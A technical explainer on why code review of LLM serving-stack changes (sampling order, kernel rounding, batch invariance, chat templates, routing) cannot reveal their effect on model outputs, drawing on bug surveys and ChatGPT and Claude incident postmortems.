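# Reviewing changes to model-serving code whose effect on behavior cannot be read from the diff

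## How a model is served and what a code reviewer sees

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a user's text. The serving stack is all the software and hardware, apart from the weights, that turns a user's request into a reply. It puts the message into the form the model expects, finds a machine to run the model on, does the arithmetic, picks each word of the reply and sends the reply back. Engineers change this code all the time, mostly to make it faster or cheaper or to run it on new chips. These changes may alter the model's answers even though the weights stay the same.

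At many software companies, a second engineer reviews each code change before it is merged. The reviewer reads a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. With serving code, a reviewer can read every line, judge the code sound, and approve it without knowing how it will affect the model's answers, including whether the model will still refuse the requests it refused before. Following a single request through the stack helps explain why.

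### From a message to a list of scores

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces this path through the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. Other stacks differ in detail, but the order of events is much the same.

Serving a request starts with prompt rendering, which turns messages, tool definitions and instructions into the exact token sequence the model receives. The stack joins the user's message to the operator's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, with markers between the parts to show who is speaking. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number. The model receives only these IDs, so a missing marker or a stray space changes its input, even where a person would hardly notice. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced 12 of the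 bugs they studied to tokenization, including one in the llama.cpp engine that split strings such as "china" incorrectly.

A large service runs many copies of a model, so it next has to route each request to one of them. vLLM scores each copy by multiplying its number of waiting requests by four and adding its number of running ones, then picks the copy with the lowest score. A copy with two requests waiting and ten running scores 18, so vLLM would pick a copy with none waiting and sixteen running, which scores 16. Other routers also consider which copy has already processed the opening of the same prompt, since, as *Simple is Better* (2026) explains, that copy can skip the work for the part that matches. The copies may also run on different hardware. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimizations, according to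 a company postmortem that Willison (2025) quotes. Two people who send the same message may therefore get answers from different code.

The request joins a batch on the chosen machine. A chip producing one token for one user would spend most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so the engine lays the tokens of many requests end to end and runs the model over all of them at once. Position numbers and masks stop each request from using the text of other requests, though those requests can still affect how the arithmetic rounds. With continuous batching, requests join and leave between steps, so the batch changes shape at every iteration (*LLM-Emu*, 2026).

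The forward pass is the arithmetic of running tokens through the model once. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV (key-value) cache for later passes to reuse. Each later pass, called a decode step, processes only the newest token. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out the individual numerical operations on the chip, and engineers rewrite them often because most speed gains come from them. Engineers also use quantization, which stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. Quantization depends on the parts of the stack agreeing on precision. In one bug that Liu and colleagues describe, a model converted at 8-bit precision produced wrong tokens when it ran on an engine set to a 16-bit format.

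At the end of the pass, the model produces logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Some requests also constrain the output. For example, if an application needs the answer to be either "Positive" or "Negative", vLLM can set the logits of all tokens that would break this rule to minus infinity, so they cannot be selected.

### From scores to an answer

The stack turns logits into probabilities and picks one token. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Most chat products instead sample a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the conversion, so that token i gets probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is its logit. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the leading tokens, a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more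 even, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding by convention. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either cut, the stack rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose the model has four candidates for the next token, A to D, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With top-p at 0.9, A and B together reach only 0.85, so C stays in and D drops out. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.95, gives about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.

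| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Top-k 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the adjustments also matters. Suppose the temperature is 2 and top-p is 0.9. If the code applies temperature first, the probabilities of A, B and C add up to only about 0.88, so top-p keeps D, and D is sampled about 12% of the time. If the code applies top-p first, it removes D before temperature can raise its probability, so D is never sampled. A diff that swapped these steps might be two lines long and look like a cleanup.

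After the stack picks a token, it adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again. One different token early on therefore changes the input to every later step, and two answers that first differ at the fifth word may have little in common by the fiftieth. Some stacks speed up this loop with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those that satisfy an acceptance rule.

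Output parsing comes last. After each step, the engine turns token IDs back into text. It stops if the answer has reached its length limit, or if the model has produced its end-of-text token or a string that the caller named as a stopping point. Gordic notes that vLLM removes a stop string from the reply but leaves a stop token in. Further code then sorts the text into the fields an application expects, such as a visible answer or a tool call. A fault at this stage can spoil a reply even when the model generated the right tokens.

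### What reviewers and tests ordinarily check

Code review at Google is a well-documented example of the normal procedure. An author uploads a change, a tool displays the diff, and colleagues comment on it line by line until one of them marks it "looks good to me". Google requires three kinds of approval, though one person often gives them all. Another engineer confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author says. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the code belongs there. Someone with proven command of the programming language checks the style. Google values review more for keeping code understandable to other engineers over time than for catching errors.

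Tests cover much of what a reviewer cannot check by reading the diff. Bender's *Testing Overview* gives a minimal example, a calculator that must subtract 5 from 2. The test's author writes down the expected result, −3, then runs the code and compares. A reviewer who sees a passing test for each case no longer has to work through the cases mentally. Testing has a good record in conventional software. Bender reports that in 2005 the team behind Google's search web server was struggling with buggy releases, and at one point more than 80% of them contained faults that affected users and forced a rollback. The team began to require tests with every new change, and within a year the number of emergency releases had halved.

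In continuous integration, engineers merge their work into a shared codebase frequently, and each merge triggers a build and a run of the tests. DORA's *continuous integration*, a guide from a research program on software delivery, recommends running tests both before and after the merge. The two sets of tests can differ. Tannenbaum's *Continuous Integration* gives Google's rule of thumb that only fast, reliable tests should hold up a merge, and slower ones should run afterwards. This suits a simple program like a calculator, but a test that loads a large language model onto several chips and collects thousands of answers is slow, and its results vary between runs if the answers involve sampling. Under Google's rule, it would run after the merge, if at all.

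Reading a diff is usually enough when someone can state the program's intended output in advance. A reviewer who knows what subtraction should do can read the new lines and check that they do it. In serving code, the reviewer can often still say what a given function should do, such as "keep the smallest group of tokens whose total probability reaches p". But the model's answer also depends on billions of weights that aren't in the diff, and nobody can run those in their head. There is usually no single right answer to compare the output with either, since an engineer couldn't write down in advance the expected reply to, for example, a request for advice about a difficult landlord.

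Liu and colleagues regard the lack of a test oracle, a source of the expected answer, as a key difficulty in testing inference engines. They examined 929 bugs from the public trackers of five engines, in reports up to December 2024. Crashes were the most common symptom, but over 35% of the bugs had other symptoms. In 102 cases, users complained about the tokens the model generated: garbled characters in 37, meaningless text in 20, answers that differed between setups even with randomness switched off in 17, odd lengths in 15 and endless repetition in 13. One of the inconsistent cases came from a faulty implementation, in vLLM, of the method a model uses to represent word order.

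These figures probably understate the problem for a reviewer. Public trackers contain only the bugs that someone noticed, and most of the complaints are about obviously broken output. Fluent answers that had become slightly worse, or slightly more likely to help with something harmful, would be much harder to report. Silent errors, which raise no alarm, make up only about 1% of the sample, but that may be as much because people rarely find them as because they rarely occur.

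Even in serving code that does no model arithmetic, behavior is hard to specify fully once people depend on it. Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its Messages API, the main way customers access Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week, but showing that it behaved like the old one was harder. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) notes that users of live systems often rely on edge cases and quirks that no test covers.

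### Three claims an author can make

An engineer who proposes a serving change claims, explicitly or implicitly, that the model's answers will be identical, that their probabilities will be identical, or that the answers will differ on purpose. Reviewers need to know which claim the engineer is making, because good evidence for one can be worthless for another.

The easiest claim to test is that a change leaves outputs identical. This claim is made for Anthropic's move to Rust and for most tidying of prompt-rendering code. The engineer gives the old and new versions the same inputs and compares the outputs. One genuine mismatch refutes the claim, though no finite number of matches proves it for every input. When the test involves running the model, greedy decoding removes sampling randomness from the comparison. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* says the engine's tests check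 that greedy output is the same with speculative decoding on and off. The page also warns that vLLM does not guarantee stable token probabilities from run to run, so the same request can produce different outputs with no change to the code. A mismatch therefore needs investigation before anyone blames the diff.

When a change affects how the stack samples, its author may claim only that the distribution is identical, meaning that every possible answer is exactly as likely as before. Comparing individual answers can't test this claim, because answers vary even when the distribution doesn't change. In the four-token example, two independent draws from the same distribution agree only about 44% of the time (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05²), so two runs of working code would differ more often than not. The evidence has to be statistical, and small shifts take many samples to detect. Suppose a bug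 lowers the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.58. In 1,000 draws, A should appear about 20 fewer times, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 15 in either direction. In 10,000 draws, the expected shortfall is about 200 and the chance variation is about 49, so the bug is much easier to detect.

Greedy tests cannot show whether the sampling distribution is correct. If a fault changed four tokens' probabilities from 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same token would still rank first. Every greedy comparison would pass, but users who sample would get noticeably different answers. vLLM therefore separately tests whether samples from its speculative decoder converge to the intended distribution.

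Other changes are meant to alter behavior, such as a new system prompt, a different default temperature, or a rule that sends long conversations to another model. Because the outputs are expected to differ, the reviewer needs evidence about whether the new answers are acceptable, including on requests the author did not consider. Quantization mostly belongs in this group too, although engineers seldom present it that way. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) describes the aim of KV cache quantization and related techniques as using less memory while preserving the model's accuracy. Preserving accuracy does not guarantee an identical output distribution, because a model can get the same share of test questions right while getting different ones right. Its score on those questions also does not show how it handles a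 request it ought to refuse.

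## How serving code changes behavior without showing it in the diff

Two versions of a serving stack can compute the same formulas and still give different answers. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round almost every intermediate result, so the outcome depends on details such as the order of the additions and the number of other requests in the batch. Other changes act through a setting or file that isn't in the diff, altering what the model reads or computes.

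### Order of arithmetic

Many engines compute in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. The larger the numbers, the wider the gaps between the values it can hold. From 128 to 256 it can hold every whole number, but from 256 to 512 only the even ones. Suppose a kernel adds 256, 1 and 1, rounding after each step. The first addition gives 257, exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The second addition ends the same way, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256. If the kernel adds the two 1s first, 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, which is correct.

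Kernels usually keep running totals in a wider format, which makes their errors much smaller than this one but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders and get results that differ in the last digits even in a 32-bit format. A model computes each logit from a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms, so the order of addition can change the result at many points.

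A diff might reorder additions by replacing a loop with a library call, or by changing a tile width (the size of the block a kernel works on at once) from 64 to 128. The reviewer can confirm from the diff that both versions add the same terms, but not how the sums will round, because rounding depends on values that come from the weights and the user's prompt.

### Near ties

Rounding matters most when two tokens have nearly equal logits. Between 8 and 16, neighboring bf16 values are 0.0625 apart. Suppose tokens A and B both have a logit of 12.5 after rounding, and the code breaks ties in favor of the lower token ID, which is A's. A new kernel adds the same terms in a different order, so A's total comes out slightly smaller and rounds to 12.4375. Greedy decoding now always picks B instead of A. The effect is smaller with sampling. If A and B were the only candidates, their probabilities at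 temperature 1 would move from 50% each to about 48% and 52%.

Yuan and colleagues recorded two bf16 runs of the same question in which a model wrote identical text until the next word could be "know" or "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often such reversals occur. They ran greedy decoding on six fairly small models in bf16 and then in fp16, another 16-bit format with finer steps but a narrower range. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of prompts got different text. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, one of the models, TinyLlama, gave different answers to 59. In 30 of those cases, the two leading tokens were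 exactly tied in bf16 where the answers split. Where the answers agreed, the leading token was typically ahead by about 5.9. The rounding error built up in the model's layers was much the same in both groups, so the outcome depended mainly on how close the model was to choosing another token, which a reviewer cannot read from serving code.

Every later token depends on the new choice. Of the 59 pairs of diverging answers, 24 differed in length, by up to 236 tokens. Answers with different text can still give the same result. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of problems. On GSM8K, however, 19% of its final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

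### Batch size and temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies changes in batch size as the main cause. It rejects, for ordinary serving, the common explanation that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and therefore add numbers in an unpredictable order. The kernels in a forward pass generally fix their order of addition, and a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets identical bits each time.

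When a batch is full, each core can compute whole sums for different requests. With only a few requests, many cores would be idle, so an efficient kernel splits each long sum into pieces, shares them among the cores and then adds up the partial results. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, a kernel might use four pieces of 250 in a small batch and two pieces of 500 in a larger one, and the two totals can round differently.

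*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests in it. Standard serving setups lack this property, though they usually give identical results for identical batches. An operator could in principle reproduce an answer by replaying the whole batch, but a user controls only one request in it, and the rest depends on how busy the server is.

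To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's standard settings, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

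The Feynman example covers only one prompt, and both descriptions of his birthplace are true, so it cannot show how often batching changes anything that matters. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the 1,319 GSM8K test problems through SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, at three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three loads, so an engineer who looked only at the score would have seen almost no effect.

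Models that reason at length before answering are affected more, because they encounter many more near ties. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a math competition, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth over three points. On a benchmark of 500 math problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The AIME variation disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

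A diff that changes a model's behavior may contain no arithmetic. It could raise the limit on simultaneous requests, or adjust the weights in the routing formula so that some machines run larger batches. A reviewer would reasonably assume that either change affects only speed.

### Kernel choice

Engines keep several kernels for the same operation and pick one at run time, often based on batch size. Each kernel may be repeatable on its own, but two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. Xin and colleagues found that the source code does not show which kernels will give identical results. In one test, two tile widths for an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token probabilities. By contrast, all 18 tuned settings for another type of layer, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, matched, bit for bit, the setting SGLang uses in its repeatable mode.

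FlashAttention-3, a popular attention kernel, has 18,472 configurations on the hardware that Xin and colleagues studied. They estimate that testing each one once in advance would take a four-GPU machine nearly five days. A diff may move traffic from one configuration to another by changing one number in a tuning table, or by changing only the version of a library, if the new version selects configurations by different rules.

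### Batch-invariant modes in late 2026

vLLM and SGLang both offer a batch-invariant mode, which engineers have to switch on. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels the feature as beta. It supports recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists several dozen models that developers have tested. It does not yet support certain data sizes when a model runs across several chips. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page, its mode works with several attention kernels, but with FlashInfer, one of the common choices, it can't also reuse cached openings of earlier prompts.

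The slowdown varies widely. When SGLang's deterministic mode came out, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. Xin and colleagues found a similar 39–49% rise in response time for a small model on one GPU. On larger models spread over four GPUs, each output token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM, though growing queues caused part of the largest slowdowns.

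A single repeatable request can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly keep the technique for debugging and verification. Detent, the system Xin and colleagues built, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel runs. In experiments with its settings tuned to the workload, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, but an operator would have to retune it as traffic changed.

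The existing modes also have gaps. In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, the developer monishver11 describes a vLLM test of speculative decoding with greedy sampling that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs even in batch-invariant mode, though it passed on other hardware. Xin and colleagues found that an SGLang user who sampled with a fixed random seed could get different text if another user's request in the same batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

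Where such a mode works, it makes an old and a new version much easier to compare, because the batch can no longer cause a mismatch. The two versions can still give consistently different answers if a new kernel rounds differently from the old one. A faulty engine can also produce the same wrong text every time, so repeatable output isn't necessarily correct.

### Compiler and precision settings

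A compiler turns the operations an engineer writes into kernels, and often fuses several operations into one kernel. A diff that changes only a compiler flag can cause this fusion, which can remove a rounding step. If two kernels each add 1 to a total that starts at 256, and each stores its result in bf16, the final answer is 256. A fused kernel that keeps the intermediate 257 in a 32-bit format and rounds to bf16 only at the end gives 258.

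Flags can also have effects that their names don't suggest. One environment variable turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode. For some models on recent NVIDIA GPUs, setting it also turns off torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler. A reviewer who saw only the new variable in the diff would need to already know about the effect on the compiler or look it up.

The choice of number format can introduce larger errors. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) collects silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. In one, an embedding model's results drifted because the code kept a cumulative sum in bf16. As the arithmetic above shows, a bf16 total that grows by 1 at a time never gets past 256. In another error, ERNIE 4.5 lost accuracy because part of one component used the wrong number type. Mismatched precision was also involved in a 2025 fault in how Claude picked tokens on Google's TPUs.

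Higher precision doesn't reliably make the outputs of two versions more similar. Du and colleagues recomputed only the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, and only at near ties. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of prompts that produced identical text in bf16 and fp16 by 22 to 36 percentage points in the models that benefited most. When they extended the 32-bit arithmetic to earlier layers, agreement dropped from 63% to 44%. The last-layer change also stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more. A patch meant to improve numerical precision therefore needs the same checks as one meant to improve speed.

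### Cached work

The number of tokens already in the KV cache can change how a kernel groups later sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. With 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones, a kernel that handles the two sets separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With an empty cache, the same 128 tokens fit into four blocks, so the partial sums differ even though the text and weights are the same.

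Changing the cache to keep old conversations for ten minutes instead of five can therefore alter answers, at least at near ties. Bugs in cache code can do more damage because the model may work from the wrong stored values. Liu and colleagues attribute 11 of the engine bugs in their survey to incorrect cache management, including an error in how llama.cpp shifted entries within its KV cache.

### Chat templates

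A chat template is a small script that puts messages into the format a model was trained on. It often comes with the model's files rather than the engine's code, so a new template can change every prompt without any change to the engine. According to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Using InternVL3 to perform OCR tasks yields worse results in vLLM*, the image-reading model InternVL3 had been less accurate on vLLM than on a rival engine because of an incorrect template in the model's own configuration, which the model's developers later corrected. The reply gives no measurements, so it is weak evidence, but if it is right, a line-by-line review of vLLM's code would not have found the error.

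In a better-documented case, Gu and colleagues traced a drop in the GSM8K accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on vLLM to a missing beginning-of-sequence token, and vLLM's developers confirmed the diagnosis. The model still received the whole question and wrote an answer, so nothing failed outright. In a diff, such a fault might appear as a changed default for whether the tokenizer adds the token, or as the removal of a line that seemed to duplicate work done elsewhere.

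### Code outside the diff

Some lines that are correct on their own cause bugs when combined with code the reviewer isn't looking at. Liu and colleagues describe a bug in llama.cpp in which a sampling method kept its running state in a "static" variable, one that persists between calls. That is a normal way to remember a value with a single worker, but the engine had several workers sharing the variable, so work on one request could change the state that another depended on. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to check how many workers call the function, which may be set in a different file.

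Other faults appear only on certain hardware layouts. Gu and colleagues assembled 17 silent errors as a benchmark for their diagnosis tool, Ekka, and describe four of them as arising when a model runs across several chips. An engineer who checked those changes on one GPU would have seen normal output. The faults below, from the same study, came from several parts of the stack.

| Engine and model | Symptom | Cause |
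|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama 4 | Lower accuracy when split across chips | Mismatched dimensions in a normalization step |
| vLLM, Whisper large-v3 | Incorrect output | Recording a sequence of GPU operations for later replay |
| SGLang, Qwen3.5-4B | Wrong results when split into two stages | Second stage lacked the final layer's weights |
| SGLang, DeepSeek OCR 2 | Output differed from a trusted version | Code failed to update the mask that controls which tokens the model can use |

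The study describes a second fault in how vLLM ran Gemma 3. Five of every six layers in the model use sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a stretch of recent text. In the remaining layers, each token can draw on all the preceding text. A misconfiguration in vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, was nearly 30% lower than in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which developers often treat as a reference.

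The engine gave no error or warning, and the answers looked reasonable at first glance. Asked for the total price of a food order, the model correctly worked out $15 for sandwiches, $3 for chips and $2 for cookies. It then added 15 + 15 + 15 and eventually gave a total of $100, while the reference version gave the correct $29. Gu and colleagues say in a project summary that developers took three months to find the cause. Someone reading the wrong answer would sooner suspect that the model was bad at arithmetic than that the engine was hiding part of the text from some of the model's layers.

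### What two bug surveys found

Gu and colleagues studied how common each kind of cause is. They searched the public issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang for bug reports containing words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", then read the results and removed irrelevant ones. That left 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang. They analyzed the causes of the 70 that developers had closed.

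The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score from text that looked valid. Other reports described gibberish, endless repetition, results that differed between setups, and malformed tool calls. The causes break down as follows:

| Cause | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serving framework | 30.6% | Errors in scheduling or in recording GPU operations |
| Model implementation | 25.5% | Wrong architecture settings or chat templates |
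| Kernels | 24.5% | Faults in attention and other low-level programs |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors with no mistake in the logic |

These percentages match 98 labels rather than 70 bugs (30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98), so some bugs probably have more than one cause. The last row is the most difficult for code review because it covers code whose logic was right. A reviewer looking for a logical mistake would not have found one there, and the row accounts for close to a fifth of the labels.

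This survey, too, contains only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how often serving changes go wrong.

Liu and colleagues studied a broader sample, which included all kinds of bugs from five engines. Two researchers classified each report by symptom and cause, and they agreed almost perfectly on the half of the sample that they labeled independently. They found 122 bugs that produced unexpected output, including the garbled text, meaningless answers and repetition described earlier. They attributed 88 of these to faulty functionality, such as a wrongly implemented algorithm, 26 to configuration, 15 to the surrounding hardware and software, and 13 to the handling of input and output, counting some bugs under more than one cause.

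Problems with the surrounding hardware and software, including incompatible library versions, were common across the whole sample. They usually caused crashes (237, compared with those 15 cases of unexpected output), so upgrading a library is more likely to stop an engine from running than to silently change its answers.

Liu and colleagues count only 12 silent errors among 929 bugs, while Gu and colleagues found 90 in just two engines. Much of the gap comes from how the two surveys define the term. Liu and colleagues reserve it for internal faults that the engine fails to detect, such as a conversion tool that writes a broken model file without a warning. They classify most wrong answers as unexpected output, but Gu and colleagues would call many of these silent errors because the engine did not flag them.

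## Serving and product changes that degraded ChatGPT and Claude

The two surveys cover open-source engines, whose bug reports are also public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their serving code private, so outsiders learn about its faults mainly from the accounts the companies publish after users complain. Four such accounts, from 2024 to 2026, describe faults caused by code, configuration or instructions rather than new weights.

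### ChatGPT in February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users nonsensical replies. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that includes the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth" and switches partly into Spanish a sentence later.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to a change it describes only as an optimization to the user experience. Engineers normally expect an optimization to leave a model's answers unchanged, so this one probably looked harmless. But on certain GPU configurations, the kernels that ran the model gave incorrect results, and the model chose slightly wrong token numbers. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so a number close to the right one can stand for an unrelated piece of a word. Each wrong token also became part of the input for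 choosing later tokens, which helps explain why whole paragraphs became incoherent.

OpenAI did not say how many people received such answers or which tests the change had passed. A test on an unaffected GPU configuration would not have caught the fault. Users exposed it by posting their conversations on social media. According to its status page, OpenAI announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m., reported at 11:47 that it had identified the issue, and declared ChatGPT normal at 7:14 the next morning. In its later write-up, OpenAI said only that it had rolled out a fix.

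The incident ended less than eight hours after the first notice, probably because gibberish is easy to recognize. Claude's faults the following year took weeks to find, and most of the answers they affected still made sense.

### Misrouted Claude requests in August 2025

Some Claude users began to complain of worse answers in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and began investigating late that month, when they became more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

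| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Routing fault begins to affect about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 25 | Anthropic deploys a faulty configuration to its TPU servers |
| August 25 or 26 | Anthropic deploys rewritten sampling code (it gives both dates) |
| August 29 | A load-balancing change makes the routing fault more common |
| August 31 | Routing fault reaches 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour |
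| September 2 | Anthropic rolls back the TPU configuration |
| September 4 | Anthropic fixes the routing and begins to roll back the sampling code |
| September 18 | The routing fix reaches the last platform |

The routing fault arose while Anthropic was preparing servers for a one-million-token context window. The context window is the amount of text a model can work with at once. From August 5, the routing code sent some ordinary, shorter requests to these servers, and those users got worse answers. Anthropic has not explained why the long-context servers handled short requests badly.

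The change on August 29 was a routine adjustment to load balancing, the way the router spreads requests across machines. It unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. This did damage only because the earlier fault was still there.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the share of requests affected because each person sends many requests. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the messages weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning it tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the server that had handled the first. This concentrated the bad answers on fewer people, who had a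 much worse experience than average, while others saw nothing wrong.

Misrouting affected few requests made to Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic fixed the routing logic so that short and long requests went to the right groups of servers.

### Corrupted output on TPUs

The second fault came from a performance optimization on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. Because of a misconfiguration, tokens that made no sense in context occasionally received a high probability during generation. A reply to an English question might have a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors.

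InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. Willison (2025) mentions an earlier Anthropic report of serving bugs that affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, and this was probably the same fault. The fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

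Anthropic rolled back the change and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test is easy to run and would catch a Thai greeting in an English reply, but it would miss the same fault if the improbable token were an English word.

### The approximate top-k fault

The third fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where it should always choose that token. They added a workaround to the sampling code.

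They later traced the problem to mixed precision. Claude's next-token probabilities are in bf16, but the TPU's vector processors work natively with 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, can therefore speed up some operations by converting them to 32 bits. The xla_allow_excess_precision flag, on by default, permits this. As a result, operations that had to agree on the most probable token could run at different precisions and disagree.

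The four-token example from earlier shows how a token can be dropped this way. Token A has a probability of 0.60, and the nearest value that bf16 can hold is about 0.6016. Suppose one step looks for the highest probability in bf16 and finds 0.6016. The next step works in 32 bits and keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high. A's 32-bit probability is 0.6000, so the code drops A because it is below its own rounded value. Anthropic's real code is more complicated. Its models are too big for one chip, so it spreads each model over dozens of chips and has to compare probabilities stored on different chips.

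A change merged on August 11, 2025 included a short program that reproduced the problem and traced it to the flag, which was working as designed. Two weeks later Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that removed the precision mismatch and improved the handling of tokens close to the top-p threshold. The rewrite also deleted the December workaround, because engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

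A reviewer would have had good reasons to approve this change. The engineers had a diagnosis, a program that demonstrated it and a fix, and they were removing a patch that the fix seemed to make redundant. Old workarounds make code harder to understand, and reviewers usually welcome their removal.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. Sorting all the tokens in a vocabulary by probability is slow when the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k. It finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable of those it returns, which should rarely affect an answer. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could omit the most probable token.

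If the code drops A in the four-token example, the other three tokens have a total probability of 0.40. B and C make up 87.5% of that, which is below the 90% top-p threshold, so D stays in. Correct top-p sampling would have kept A and excluded D.

| Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9, working correctly | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9, A missing | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
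| Greedy decoding, working correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
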